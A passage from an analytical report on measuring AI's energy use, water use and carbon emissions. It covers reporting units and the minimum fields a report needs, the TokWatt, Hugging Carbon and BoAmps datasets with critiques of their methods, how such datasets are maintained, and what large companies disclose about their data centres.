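SCI for AI's unit is a token "processed", and for agents the result depends heavily on which tokens that includes. In the coding sessions that Hausfather analysed, the model wrote only 0.4% of the tokens, so the same energy works out at about 0.05 Wh per 1,000 tokens processed or 13 Wh per 1,000 tokens written. Images and seconds of video have a similar weakness as units. An image 2,048 pixels square has 16 times as many pixels as one 512 pixels square, but each counts as one image.

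A workflow execution is closer to what a user wants from an agent, but measuring energy per execution treats failed and successful runs the same. Suppose one agent uses 100 Wh per run and succeeds half the time, while another uses 150 Wh and succeeds nine times in ten. The first uses less energy per run but more per completed task, at 200 Wh compared with about 167 Wh for the second.

As with the bench tests, it is hard to agree on when a task is done. A coding task might be complete when the program passes its tests, or only when a colleague accepts the change. Navveen Balani, who led the work on SCI for AI, argues on the Green Software Foundation's site that AI efficiency should reflect the value delivered, which is even harder to define. Agents can also set off many other services, some of which don't use AI, and the foundation says that work on who should account for these chains of services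 is at an early stage.

If a report gives total energy alongside the number of answers, input and output tokens, and tasks attempted and completed, readers can calculate whichever ratio they need, so the report doesn't have to commit to one unit.

### One record filled in

The record below describes the invented agency's six minutes of service. Details the original example didn't need, such as the date and the accelerator type, are also invented. "Measured" includes facts read from logs or equipment labels.

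| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | 1,000 chat answers | measured |
| Tokens | 150,000 read, 300,000 written | measured |
| Model | open-weight chat model, 30 billion parameters, version 2 | measured |
| Hardware | one server with four H100 accelerators | measured |
| Period | 3 November 2026, 10:00 to 10:06 | measured |
| Load | 32 requests at once on average | measured |
| Accelerator electricity | 200 Wh | measured |
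| Rest of server | 90 Wh | measured |
| PUE | 1.2, the building's annual average | estimated |
| Total electricity | 348 Wh | estimated |
| Electricity while idle | outside the six minutes | unknown |
| Carbon intensity | 350 g per kWh, German grid average, location-based | estimated |
| Emissions from electricity | 122 g | estimated |
| Server manufacture | 8.6 g, assuming 3,000 kg over four years | estimated |
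| Cooling water | no meter | unknown |
| Water at power stations | no data | unknown |
| Share of training | developer hasn't published it | unknown |
| Users' devices | no data | unknown |

The agency metered its server, but the total is still an estimate because the PUE is an annual average. The record also would not be a full SCI for AI consumer score, which includes users' devices and monitoring tools.

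The status column takes almost no effort to fill in. *Sustainability Well-Known URI* (2026), a draft standard for publishing the energy use of online services, requires a similar field, with entries such as "hardware-metered" and "third-party-modeled".

Omitting a single field can make the record misleading. Without the boundary field, the agency could report its accelerator electricity alone, as 0.20 Wh per answer. The chatbot would then look more efficient than Google's Gemini at 0.24 Wh, even though it uses 45% more on the full count.

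The hardware field also keeps readers from mistaking a chip's efficiency for a model's. Suppose a second agency reports 0.23 Wh per answer from its own model on the newer B200 chip. The chip could explain most of the difference from the first agency's figure, because the B200 used a median of 35% less energy than the H100 in tests by Chung and colleagues.

Load matters more than either. If the invented server gave only 100 answers in six minutes at night but drew 60% as much power, each answer would use 2.1 Wh, six times the daytime figure. If a report left out the load, the same model on the same machine would appear to have two very different footprints.

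An undated figure is easy to misuse, since Google's median fell 33-fold in a year. A date in the wrong field can be just as confusing. The GPT-3 record by Jouneaux and Cabot puts January 2025 in the field for the measurement date, although the model came out in 2020, so a reader could easily take its training figures for recent ones. Timing also affects carbon within a single month. In the university cluster example, Mozafari and colleagues cut emissions from 665 to 450 kg by moving jobs to hours with cleaner power, without using less electricity.

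### Uptake so far

Few researchers report energy or emissions, and there is little sign of anyone using a common format. In *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research*, Hershcovich, Webersinke and colleagues (2022) proposed an early format, a "climate performance model card" for people with limited information about their hardware. They also read 100 papers from EMNLP 2021, a language processing conference, and found that 28% gave the duration of training, 3% gave the location and none gave energy or emissions.

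Newer surveys show some progress but disagree about how much. Chiu found that 57.3% of 1,000 ICML 2025 papers described their computing resources, 9.0% reported energy use and 5.9% reported carbon emissions. The paper gives both 1.4% and 1.8% as the share reporting all three. Chiu compares the 57.3% with 17% for a sample of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019. Henderson and colleagues found that 46 of 100 NeurIPS 2019 papers named their hardware, so the size of the increase depends heavily on what counts as describing computing resources.

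McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, used a language model to read all 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. About 40% gave some measure of the computation they used, and about 1% mentioned environmental impact. Counting any mention of environmental impact is a looser test than counting carbon figures, so the 1% share should be higher than Chiu's 5.9%, unless the two conferences differ a lot.

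The automated count may have missed some papers. In a trial on 200 of them, the five strongest language models agreed on more than 90% of answers, but agreement is a weak check when so few papers mention the environment. If two papers in 200 did and one model missed both, it would still agree with a perfect reader on 99% of the papers. The survey is still useful on formats, because McGinness and colleagues found no standard way of reporting computation, power or emissions among the few papers that did consider sustainability. They want conferences to require a carbon figure with every submission.

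Companies have barely started using SCI for AI. The first group to receive structured help with it are Amadeus, AVEVA, Schneider Electric and Siemens, according to the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Bootcamp*. Each is applying the method to one of its own systems in a 12-week programme that began in June 2026. After four of the six sessions, they had not yet made the final decisions on how to calculate their scores. The foundation planned to submit SCI for AI to the International Organization for Standardization in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*, but the bootcamp announcement still gives the date as "later this year".

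BoAmps has a linked collection on Hugging Face. The *Reporting of the AI's energy consumption* guide describes this collection as a temporary test and gives no record count for it. Mozafari et al. and Santosh et al. demonstrate their tools only on their own examples.

Model cards, the information pages that developers publish with open models, are more likely to be widely used because developers already write them. Hugging Face's cards have fields for estimated training emissions, hardware, location and training time, though Castaño found that the share of models reporting emissions had stalled. Jouneaux and Cabot propose adding water use and the energy used for each kind of task, in a format that software can check. Checking would help even with their own sample, which gives percentages as 100.0 although the checker described in the paper accepts only values between 0 and 1.

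### The smallest useful set of fields

The omissions above point to a short list. To compare two energy figures, a reader needs:

1. the amount of work, with tokens read and written where they apply
2. the total electricity, and whether it is measured or estimated
3. the equipment counted: accelerators, rest of server, idle machines, building
4. the model and version
5. the type and number of accelerators
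6. the load, such as the average number of requests handled at once
7. the dates of the measurement

A carbon comparison needs an eighth field, the carbon intensity with its region and type (average, marginal or market-based). A small team will rarely have good data on water or hardware manufacture, so both can stay optional, provided that the report makes clear whether its carbon total includes manufacture.

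The dataset from Mozafari and colleagues comes closest to covering this list. It includes hardware, workload, utilisation and dates, but lacks an explicit statement of which equipment the energy figure covers. BoAmps can hold most of the eight fields, but a contributor can submit a valid file that is too vague to use. The BoAmps guide gives the example of 10,000 inferences on images of various sizes, run somewhere in the cloud.

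Chiu's five metrics for the invented agency would be 0.348 kWh, 122 grams, 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.2 and Germany. They omit the number of answers, 1,000, so nobody could calculate the energy per answer. The list alone also doesn't show whether the energy figure already includes the building's overhead. A reader who assumed it didn't would multiply by 1.2 again and get 0.418 kWh. The five metrics are better suited to research projects, where the total footprint is what matters.

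A team that runs its own machines should be able to fill in the eight fields in minutes, since most of the entries are already in the job's log or the paper's methods section. Software can reduce the work further. In 2026 benoit-cty, a contributor to the measuring tool CodeCarbon, proposed an option for the tool to write its results directly in BoAmps format. Chiu's *Position* also accepts approximate estimates, so researchers with few resources can take part. Chiu puts CodeCarbon's error at about 20%, which is good enough to reveal a tenfold difference but not to rank two models that are 15% apart.

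Some researchers can't install such a tool because someone else manages the cluster they share. They can use the simple mode of the calculator from Mozafari and colleagues, which needs only the type of accelerator, the running time and the location, and gives a range of uncertainty. The range is important because an estimate based on maximum power can be too high. If the invented agency multiplied the maximum power of its four accelerators, 700 watts each, by six minutes, it would get 280 Wh, 40% above the 200 Wh it measured. That happens to be close to the 290 Wh used by the whole server, so a reader who didn't know that the estimate covered only the accelerators could take it for an accurate reading.

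Reporting expectations could also rise with the amount of computing a project uses. This seems sensible, because a few large training runs use far more electricity than many small experiments. *Position* (2026), a paper on open-source models that shares its short title with Chiu's, recommends this approach for conference checklists. It also recommends that major open-source releases report training emissions and water use by 2027.

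Teams that rent a model through an online service have a harder problem. They can record the work done, the model's name and the dates, but only the provider knows the equipment, the load and the electricity used. One company in the Green Software Foundation's programme knew how much data passed through its system but not how much power the hardware used, and it wasn't clear whether the software provider or the hardware's owner should supply that figure. Guibert, Bekri and colleagues (2026), in *Why Measuring AI Environmental Impact of Organisations is Non-Trivial?*, met similar obstacles when measuring the AI services that organisations use, and list providers' lack of transparency among the causes. A shorter form wouldn't help these teams, because they would still have to enter the electricity use as "unknown".

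## Building and maintaining an open dataset

A team that rents a model and has to enter its electricity use as "unknown" can look up published figures for similar work. Someone has to collect those figures, adjust them to a common boundary and keep them current. Bahi, a researcher at Chadli Bendjedid University in Algeria, has collected and adjusted figures for the electricity used in inference. Version 0.1.0 of the resulting database, TokWatt, contains 134 estimates from 13 sources and covers 20 tasks, from classifying a text to a day's work with coding agents.

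### Choosing and copying the figures

From 25 October 2026, Bahi searched the web for published figures and followed the citations in each source to find more. An estimate qualifies for TokWatt if it meets five conditions:

1. The source reports its own measurement, model or disclosure for an identifiable unit of work.
2. The value converts to watt-hours per unit.
3. The source describes its method well enough to classify the boundary, or TokWatt records that it doesn't.
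4. The source is publicly available at a stable address.
5. It appeared in 2023 or later.

The first condition matters because many articles often cite the same number. If every article that repeats de Vries's 3 Wh counted as a separate estimate, the most popular figure would dominate the results. TokWatt includes a second-hand report only when it adds information, and never uses one to calculate a typical value.

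The third condition is less strict than it appears, because a source can meet it without stating a method. Bahi included Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT on this basis. Bahi also applies the second condition loosely, since the row for Mistral AI has emissions and water but no energy.

Bahi describes the collection as a curated selection of English-language sources, not a systematic review. It leaves out a lot of measured data. The ML.ENERGY benchmark supplies only two rows, although its 2026 study covered 1,858 configurations, and AI Energy Score supplies none. As a result, 98 of the 134 rows come from models and only 22 from direct measurements. Adding more ML.ENERGY results should be fairly easy with the project's data toolkit. According to the ML.ENERGY Newsletter, the toolkit is already used by OpenG2G, an outside project that simulates data centres and power grids.

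For each estimate, TokWatt records the value and unit exactly as published, the conversion to watt-hours, any interval, the model, the hardware, the number of tokens and the period the data describe. A "locator" gives the table, figure or section that contains the number, so a reader can check a row in a minute or two. Mistakes in the sources go into a notes field. For example, one study gives a standard deviation of "0515" Wh, which has almost certainly lost its decimal point.

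The locator must also identify the version of the source. In the study that infers energy from response times, an early version gave 39 Wh for a long task on OpenAI's o3, and a later version gave 12.2 Wh. Bahi copied the values from version 5 and spot-checked them against version 6. Someone who looked up the first version would find different numbers and might conclude that TokWatt's values had been copied wrongly.

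### Labelling the boundary

Each row has five boundary labels: accelerators, the rest of the server, idle machines, building overhead and hardware manufacture. Each label can be "yes", "approx", "partial", "no" or "unknown". "No" and "unknown" need to be separate because an analyst can correct for a component that is known to be missing, but can only guess when it is unclear whether the component was included.

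Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, 127 include the accelerators, 112 include the rest of the server, and 94 fully include the building. Only one fully includes idle machines, and none includes manufacturing. Five state no boundary.

Because of these gaps, Bahi set the common boundary at the server plus the building, excluding idle machines and manufacture. Most sources already report this or need only one correction to match it. Adding idle machines to every row would have meant applying Google's idle share to companies that may run their machines very differently. TokWatt's values therefore understate the complete footprint, especially for services with long quiet periods.

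TokWatt does not label its estimates by how closely they correspond to measured cases. WattGPU, an online calculator, labels each estimate by its distance from the 42 language models and eight GPUs in its tests. A similar label in TokWatt would distinguish a modelled figure for a well-tested open model from one for a closed model of unknown size.

### Harmonisation and its factors

Harmonisation adjusts the figures to the common boundary. Bahi multiplies each published value by one factor:

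- 1.72 if the source counts the accelerators but not the rest of the server
- 1.13 if it counts the server but not the building
- 1 in all other cases, including when the boundary is unknown

The 1.13 factor is the median of four PUE values in the sources, which range from 1.09 for Google to 1.27 for DeepSeek. The 1.72 factor is the ratio of Google's full energy count to its accelerator energy. Three estimates need the 1.72 factor, 19 need the 1.13 factor, and the other 110 stay as published.

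Bahi checks the larger factor, 1.72, on Google's two figures for Gemini. Multiplying the narrow figure of 0.10 Wh by this factor gives 0.17 Wh, but Elsworth and colleagues measured 0.24 Wh under the full boundary. Bahi attributes the gap to the narrow figure covering only the most efficient data centres, since harmonisation can't correct for how busy the machines are.

That explanation is right, but the check doesn't test whether 1.72 is the correct factor. Google's 0.24 Wh is 1.72 times the fleet's accelerator energy of 0.14 Wh, so the check compares 0.10 × 1.72 with 0.14 × 1.72, and the ratio would be about 70% whatever the factor was.

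The factor is in fact slightly too high for TokWatt's own boundary. Google's total includes idle machines, which account for 10% of it, and TokWatt's boundary leaves them out. Without them, the full count is 90% of Google's total and the accelerators are still 58%:

0.90 / 0.58 = 1.55

A factor of 1.55 would reduce the harmonised narrow figure from 0.17 to about 0.16 Wh. The breakdown for Google's most efficient sites supports this correction, because the ratio there without idle machines is (0.10 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 0.10 = 1.5.

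But both ratios come from Google's own hardware, and two of the three rows that use the factor come from ML.ENERGY's tests on Nvidia chips. A typical Nvidia server with eight H100s can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which the accelerators account for 5.6. With a PUE of 1.13, that gives a ratio of about 2.1. Maximum ratings probably exaggerate the share of the other parts, but 1.55 could easily be too low for these machines. A separate factor for each type of server would be better than one for all.

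The choice between 1.55 and 1.72 doesn't change any of TokWatt's typical values, because none of the three rows is used to calculate one. Another inconsistency could matter more, because it affects six rows, some of which are used to calculate the typical image and video values. The six rows come from journalists at MIT Technology Review, who doubled accelerator readings to account for everything else. TokWatt leaves those values as they are, so it effectively uses a factor of 2 for them and 1.72 for similar readings from other sources.

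### Reference values

For each task, TokWatt uses a selection rule to choose the most relevant rows. Its reference value is the median of those rows, and its range runs from their lowest lower bound to their highest upper bound.

| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Rows used | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 | 5 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 | 2 |
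| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 | 2 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 | 2 |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 | 1 |
| One coding-agent session | 321 | 41–1,200 | 2 | 2 |

The short-answer value is the one people are most likely to quote. Its rule selects first-hand estimates for the default model of a major assistant in 2025–2026, or for a generic large service. Seven rows qualify:

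| Row | Wh | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues, Gemini | 0.24 | measured |
| Epoch AI, ChatGPT | 0.30 | modelled |
| Oviedo and colleagues, generic large model | 0.31 | modelled |
| Altman, ChatGPT | 0.34 | not stated |
| Response-time study, GPT-4o | 0.42 | modelled |
| Response-time study, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 0.67 | modelled |
| Response-time study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.95 | modelled |

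The middle row is Altman's, so the reference value for a short answer, 0.34 Wh, has no stated method or boundary. The result doesn't depend much on that row. Without it, the median would be 0.37 Wh. If Altman counted only accelerators, the row would become 0.58 Wh and the median would rise to 0.42 Wh. "Roughly 0.3 to 0.4 Wh" is a fair summary of the evidence for 2025, but the second decimal place in 0.34 means very little.

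The value for a reasoning answer has much weaker support. Nine of its ten rows come from the response-time study, which supplies 91 of the 134 rows in the database. The median falls halfway between that study's estimates for DeepSeek-R1 on Microsoft's servers (4.33 Wh) and o3 (5.15 Wh). All nine rows share its doubtful batch size of eight, so they could all be too high, and the range of 1.1 to 34 Wh wouldn't show it. The tenth row, 3.91 Wh from Oviedo and colleagues, is reasonably close to the median, but the bench tests by Chung and colleagues averaged 1.28 Wh per reasoning problem. Multiplied by 1.72, that is 2.2 Wh, less than half of TokWatt's value. The bench tests used open models, many smaller than the commercial ones, so some difference is expected.

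The 150 Wh figure for a delegated agent task is one person's average, taken from Hausfather's eight weeks of logs. The 321 Wh figure for a session is harder to interpret because it is the midpoint between Couch's 41 Wh and Hausfather's 600 Wh and is far from both. Reporting the two original values would be more informative.

These weak values have a large effect when TokWatt's calculator scales them up. In Bahi's example, a billion people each use twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, which requires an average of 63 gigawatts. That is nearly the average power that the research firm Gartner projects for all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi presents the example as an illustration of scale, not a forecast, but over 99% of the total comes from the one row from Hausfather's logs.

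Twelve of the 19 reference values each have only one source, and TokWatt marks them as such. Nine of these are for simple tasks, such as classifying an image, and all nine come from one study that ran its models without batching.

### Validation and release

A script checks that the labels use the permitted terms, that the tables link to each other correctly and that second-hand reports stay out of the reference values. It can't detect a misread number, so Bahi also compared every row with its source. Anthropic's Claude, an AI assistant, had helped find sources and copy values.

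The same person designed the database, chose the rows and checked them, so an independent check by a second reader would add a lot. The second reader wouldn't have to repeat all the work. If they checked 30 randomly chosen rows and found no errors, the error rate would very likely be below 10%.

Bahi also tests how much the harmonisation factors affect seven of the reference values. Five don't change under any alternative, and the largest change is 12%, so the exact factors hardly matter. The test doesn't vary the selection rules, which matter far more. For example, the reference value for a short video is 124 Wh, while the median of all nine video rows is 29 Wh. The rule excludes very short clips and small models, which is defensible, but another editor could reasonably have chosen differently and published a value about a quarter as large.

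The release consists of ten tables, a data dictionary, the scripts and a calculator that runs in a web browser. One script regenerates every figure in the accompanying paper. Anyone who would rather use a factor of 1.55 than 1.72 can change it and rebuild the results with a single command.

### Estimating thousands of models from their web pages

TokWatt can only include models that someone has already studied. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, tried to cover far more by estimating training emissions from the information on Hugging Face model pages. They started with 6,638 repositories that had at least 5,000 downloads and removed copies and compressed versions, which left 5,227 models. Their basic formula is:

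emissions = operations × (chip power / chip speed) × PUE × time factor × carbon intensity

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each training token. The time factor allows for restarts, debugging and delays between chips.

The formula assumes that a chip working at 40% of its top speed draws 40% of its maximum power, but real chips draw much more. Epoch AI's estimate for ChatGPT, for example, assumes 10% of top speed and 70% of maximum power. The time factor in *Hugging Carbon* therefore has to correct for this underestimate of power as well as for the delays it is supposed to cover.

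Few pages contain all the inputs. Of the 5,227 models, 18% have a page that gives the type of GPU, 3% the training time and 1% the region. Only 15 have a figure for electricity use. Wang and colleagues sort the models into three tiers. Tier 1 models have enough detail to calculate emissions in more than one way. Tier 2 models have some of the inputs, and the team fills in the rest from patterns in Tier 1. Tier 3 models have little more than the number of parameters, or nothing usable, and those with nothing usable get the average for comparable models. About half of the repositories in the paper's count are in Tier 3, although that count still includes the duplicates.

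*Hugging Carbon* estimates that training the popular open models released by August 2025 emitted about 60,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, plus or minus 24,000. A few very large models account for much of this, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 8,176 tonnes, about a seventh of the total. The study counts only the run that produced each released model and leaves out failed runs and experiments, so the total is best read as a minimum, as the paper intends. Mistral AI's broader analysis of a single model came to 20,400 tonnes.

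To test the method, Wang and colleagues compared its results with the emissions disclosed on 292 developers' pages. After they excluded the largest and smallest 5% of errors, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figure and 82% were within a factor of three. This is accurate enough for a total over thousands of models, where some of the errors cancel out, but too rough for comparing two models. A Tier 3 average gives almost no information about the particular model it is assigned to.

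Disclosed figures can be badly wrong too. The team rejected 46 of the 338 it found. One page for a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model listed 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times the usual estimate for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The figure has since disappeared from the page. Another page listed 0.04 grams for training a text-moderation model, equivalent to about one second of work by a single GPU. Hugging Face could catch mistakes like these with a simple plausibility check when a developer fills in the field. So far, only 2,422 of its 2.1 million repositories use the field.

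The paper's own averages need a similar check. It gives the average emissions of training as 0.13 to 0.16 tonnes per exaFLOP, or billion billion operations. At the speed the paper lists for an A100, one chip finishes that many operations in 53 minutes. At 400 watts, it would use about 0.36 kWh, and generating that emits about 0.16 kilograms on an average grid. The published averages therefore look about a thousand times too high, most likely because of a mistake in the unit. The 60,000-tonne total doesn't seem to share the error, since the estimates for individual models are close to the disclosed figures. But anyone who used the averages to calculate a model's emissions would get a result that is far too high.

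The split by country should also be read with care. Wang and colleagues attribute 23,000 tonnes to the United States and 20,000 to China. Only 54 models have a stated region, so most of that split depends on where the developer is based, and a company can easily train a model abroad.

### Collecting measurements from volunteers

BoAmps takes a third approach and asks people who run models to contribute their own measurements. This could produce data that the other two methods can't, such as the energy one model uses on the same task on ten different machines. Contributors also know details that outsiders have to guess, including which hardware they used and how busy it was.

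The project has a working format, but its public dataset is so far only a test collection on Hugging Face. An early version of its guide, *Reporting of the AI's energy consumption*, called an open dataset the "final objective". Filling in a detailed form is extra work, and contributors get little in return. The project has tried to reduce that work with a simplified web form and a tool that converts results from the measuring software CodeCarbon.

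A contributed database also needs editing. The BoAmps checking program confirms that a report follows the format, but a report with a misplaced decimal point can pass. Some fields accept free text, so *Reporting of the AI's energy consumption* asks contributors to write "randomForest" instead of "Random forest" or "Random_forest". If they don't, a search for one spelling will miss the others. An editor would have to correct these entries or replace the free text with a fixed list.

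The sample would be skewed even if every report were correct. Volunteers can measure only machines they control, so the database would mostly contain measurements of open models running on laptops and university servers. Those results would be useful to people with similar machines, but of little use for estimating the footprint of the large commercial services that answer most chat queries, unless the operators contributed too.

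### Upkeep

Environmental engineers have maintained shared life-cycle inventory databases for more than twenty years. These databases record the materials, energy and emissions involved in making products such as a kilogram of steel. The US Life Cycle Inventory Database is free to use and has relied on a national laboratory and public money since 2003. Ecoinvent, a Swiss non-profit organisation, sells licences to pay for staff and regular releases. Under both arrangements, someone is responsible for updating the data, which is not the case for most AI footprint datasets.

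Version numbers are the easiest part of maintaining a dataset. TokWatt publishes each release with its own number and a list of changes, and its calculator shows which version it uses. A study that cites version 0.1.0 will remain reproducible after the values change. The maintainer also has to watch for new versions of existing sources. Oviedo and colleagues, for example, published the same median of 0.31 Wh first in a preprint and then in the journal *Joule*, so a careless update could count it twice.

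Old values are a harder problem because, although every row in TokWatt records the period it describes, there is no general rule for when a value expires. All seven rows behind the short-answer value come from work first published in 2025, so a rule that retired figures after twelve months would have left that set nearly empty on the day of release. But Google's median fell so fast that a value from early 2025 may already be far off. A reasonable compromise would be to give each reference value a review date and show a warning once that date passes. Some life-cycle data formats already have a field for a dataset's expiry date. Expired rows should stay in the tables, because researchers need them to study how energy use changes.

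A dataset's licence determines who can build on it. Bahi releases TokWatt's data under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use with attribution, so a carbon-accounting firm can put the values in its product. The code is under the MIT licence, which is similarly permissive. The maintainer also has to check the terms of any data they add. A single published number is usually free to copy, but copying a large part of someone else's database may need permission, and non-commercial terms like CLEER's rule out such copying.

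Anyone can propose a new row for TokWatt through GitHub, the site that hosts it. The row has to pass the automatic checks, and then Bahi, the only maintainer, compares it with the source. The database therefore depends on one person's time and judgement. A second editor could approve the rows that Bahi adds, and both could publish their reasons when they reject a figure. These safeguards would matter most when a company disputes an unfavourable figure or submits a favourable one.

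Conflicts of interest are more likely in the sources than in the database. Bahi declares none, but three of the seven short-answer rows come from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft employees. TokWatt labels the first two as a company study and a company statement, but lists the third, by Oviedo and colleagues, only as a journal article. A field for the authors' employer and funder would make these ties visible and take almost no work to add. It would also help with academic sources. Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation partly funded the software behind ML.ENERGY, and companies including Google, Cisco and Salesforce have also supported the research. A reader comparing Google's figures with a rival's would want to know about such ties, even though they don't make the measurements wrong.

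The work of maintaining a dataset depends on the approach. At ten minutes a row, rechecking all of TokWatt would take about three working days, so a university department or a public agency could do it twice a year. *Hugging Carbon* needs more work, because Wang and colleagues used an AI model to interpret inconsistent pages and five people to review a sample of the results. They estimate that the site gains between 2,000 and 4,000 popular models each year. BoAmps would need a permanent editor if many people started to contribute.

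TokWatt is stored in its author's personal GitHub account. Its open licence would let someone else continue from a copy if the author stopped, but users would have to find that copy and decide whether to trust it. Depositing each release in a public research archive, as CodeCarbon does with its software, would give it a permanent address. In the longer term, an agency such as ADEME could host the dataset, as it already runs a public footprint database and has staff to review submissions.

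## Commercial secrecy and independent checking

An open dataset depends on figures from the companies that run the largest AI services, and those companies release very few. For *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, de Vries-Gao (2025) looked in October 2025 for environmental reports from eleven large buyers of AI hardware. ByteDance and the cloud company CoreWeave published none. The other nine reported on the whole company or its data centres, without separate totals for AI.

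### What the largest companies publish

De Vries-Gao ranked four of these companies on transparency for Axios in July 2026. Meta came first, Google and Microsoft roughly tied for second, and Amazon came last. The table combines the 2025 comparison with newer disclosures.

| | Meta | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Electricity by location | yes, with leased sites pooled | no | owned sites only | no |
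| On-site water by location | yes, with leased sites pooled | yes | owned sites only | "increasingly", according to Amazon |
| Water used to generate electricity | yes | no | no | no |
| AI reported separately | no | only per Gemini prompt | no | no |

Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) gives new figures for electricity and water use at 29 locations. The largest, Boydton in Virginia, used 3.1 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, an average of about 355 megawatts. Each location is a metropolitan area that can contain several data centres, although *Microsoft Shares Data Center Campus Power and Water Usage* (Miller, 2026) describes the data as covering each campus. The list leaves out leased sites, and its 29 rows add up to 15.9 terawatt-hours, only 43% of the company's electricity.

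Meta published its 2026 report on 19 November. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that the company's electricity use rose 35% and its emissions 45% in 2025. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) puts total emissions at 11.9 million tonnes after counting clean-energy contracts, or 21.7 million by the location-based method. Meta's direct water consumption fell 4% overall but rose 24% in regions with high water stress, an increase that the company-wide total alone would not have shown.

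Figures by location also let outsiders calculate things a company hasn't. De Vries-Gao combined Meta's 2023 electricity data with water factors for each local grid. One site, Prineville in Oregon, used 13% of the electricity of Meta's US data centres but accounted for 42% of the water used to generate that electricity.

Amazon reports 17.8 million tonnes of location-based emissions from electricity for 2024, more than any other company in the comparison, but it does not report how much electricity it used. Outsiders can roughly estimate the total. The companies that report both figures average 356 grams per kilowatt-hour, and at that rate Amazon would have used about 50 terawatt-hours, including its warehouses. The omission still makes Amazon's other numbers harder to use. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* cites Amazon's water efficiency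 as 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, but nobody can convert that to litres without knowing how much electricity its data centres use.

*Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* found that 13 of the 20 largest data-centre operators report both PUE and water efficiency. However, some count all the water they take in, some count only the water they don't return, and others don't say which.

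### Altman's number and Google's method

Altman gave OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh per query in a parenthesis in a personal essay. The passage, which Willison (2025) quotes in full, also puts water use at 0.000085 gallons per query, or about 0.32 millilitres. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed "a real number" but pointed out that many details were missing. Altman didn't say which models or equipment the figure covers, or whether it includes idle machines.

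Dividing Altman's water figure by his energy figure gives about 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour. Google's Gemini figures, which cover only cooling water, give a similar 1.08. Meta reported 3.9 litres per kilowatt-hour for electricity generation alone in 2024, so Altman's water figure probably leaves out power stations. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not include a sentence explaining what the figure covers.

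Google published its estimate of 0.24 Wh per prompt with a formula, a list of equipment and a breakdown, so readers can object to specific choices, such as using a median or omitting training. They still have to trust Google's measurements. A footnote in Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* says the per-prompt estimates "have not been independently verified".

Anthropic had published no comparable figure as of August 2026.

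### The case for secrecy

Boris Gamazaychikov of Sustainable AI Group told Axios that companies are reluctant to share data because they compete with each other and many are publicly traded. The case for secrecy is serious. Energy use depends on computation, so a published figure could help rivals work out a model's size, the efficiency of its hardware and the cost of an answer. Combined with total electricity use, it could also reveal the volume of traffic. Figures for individual sites could weaken a company's position when it negotiates for power, or help someone planning an attack. A company that reports alone also invites bad publicity. Meta, for example, is the only company that publishes its indirect water use, so only its figure can make headlines.

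How much a published energy figure reveals about a model's size depends on which other fields the company publishes. A rival who ran Epoch AI's calculation backwards from 0.3 Wh per query would get 100 billion active parameters if the chips reach 10% of their peak speed, but 50 billion at 5% and 200 billion at 20%. The rival would also have to guess the length of the answer. Publishing the accelerator type, the load and the number of tokens would make the rival's estimate much more precise, but readers need those same fields to compare two energy figures fairly.

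A company can publish its energy per answer without revealing how efficient its hardware is, because a low figure could come from good chips or a small model. Energy per token for a known model on a known chip would reveal that efficiency. Google's study omits the length of the median prompt and the energy use of each model, so it leaves out most of what a competing chip designer would want to know.

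The most convincing reason for secrecy is that energy figures can reveal a company's costs. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, 0.3 Wh corresponds to about one second on an H100. At $2 an hour, that second costs about 0.06 cents, roughly twenty times the price of the electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A rival or a large customer who knew which chip the company used could therefore use energy per answer to estimate its computing costs fairly well, and from those its profit margin.

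The argument that energy figures would reveal a service's traffic is weaker. Calculating the number of answers requires both the service's total energy and its mean energy per answer, and a company can publish one without the other. Google's figure is a median, which can't replace the mean in this calculation. ChatGPT's traffic was already public by July 2025.

A site's power supplier already reads the site's meter, so it would learn nothing new from last year's total. Future demand is more sensitive, but some of it becomes public through utilities and regulators. Harder reports that the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units in Louisiana, with more than 5,200 megawatts of capacity, to serve Meta's data centres.

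Companies can also publish one figure for a site without revealing another. Google reports water use by site but not electricity use, so de Vries-Gao tried to infer the electricity use by assuming 1.04 litres of water per kilowatt-hour at every site. The resulting emissions estimate for Google's US sites was 7.2 million tonnes, close to the 6.9 million Google reported for North America. The estimates for individual sites are much less certain. One site in Nevada had an estimated average power use of about 91 kilowatts, which is implausibly low for a large data centre. Water use per kilowatt-hour can also differ greatly between sites. Microsoft's Phoenix sites take in about 75 times as much water per kilowatt-hour as its Dublin sites.

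Companies have a good security reason to withhold hourly load data for a single building, because it could show an attacker when the site has the least spare capacity. A yearly total for a whole metropolitan area would be of little use to an attacker.

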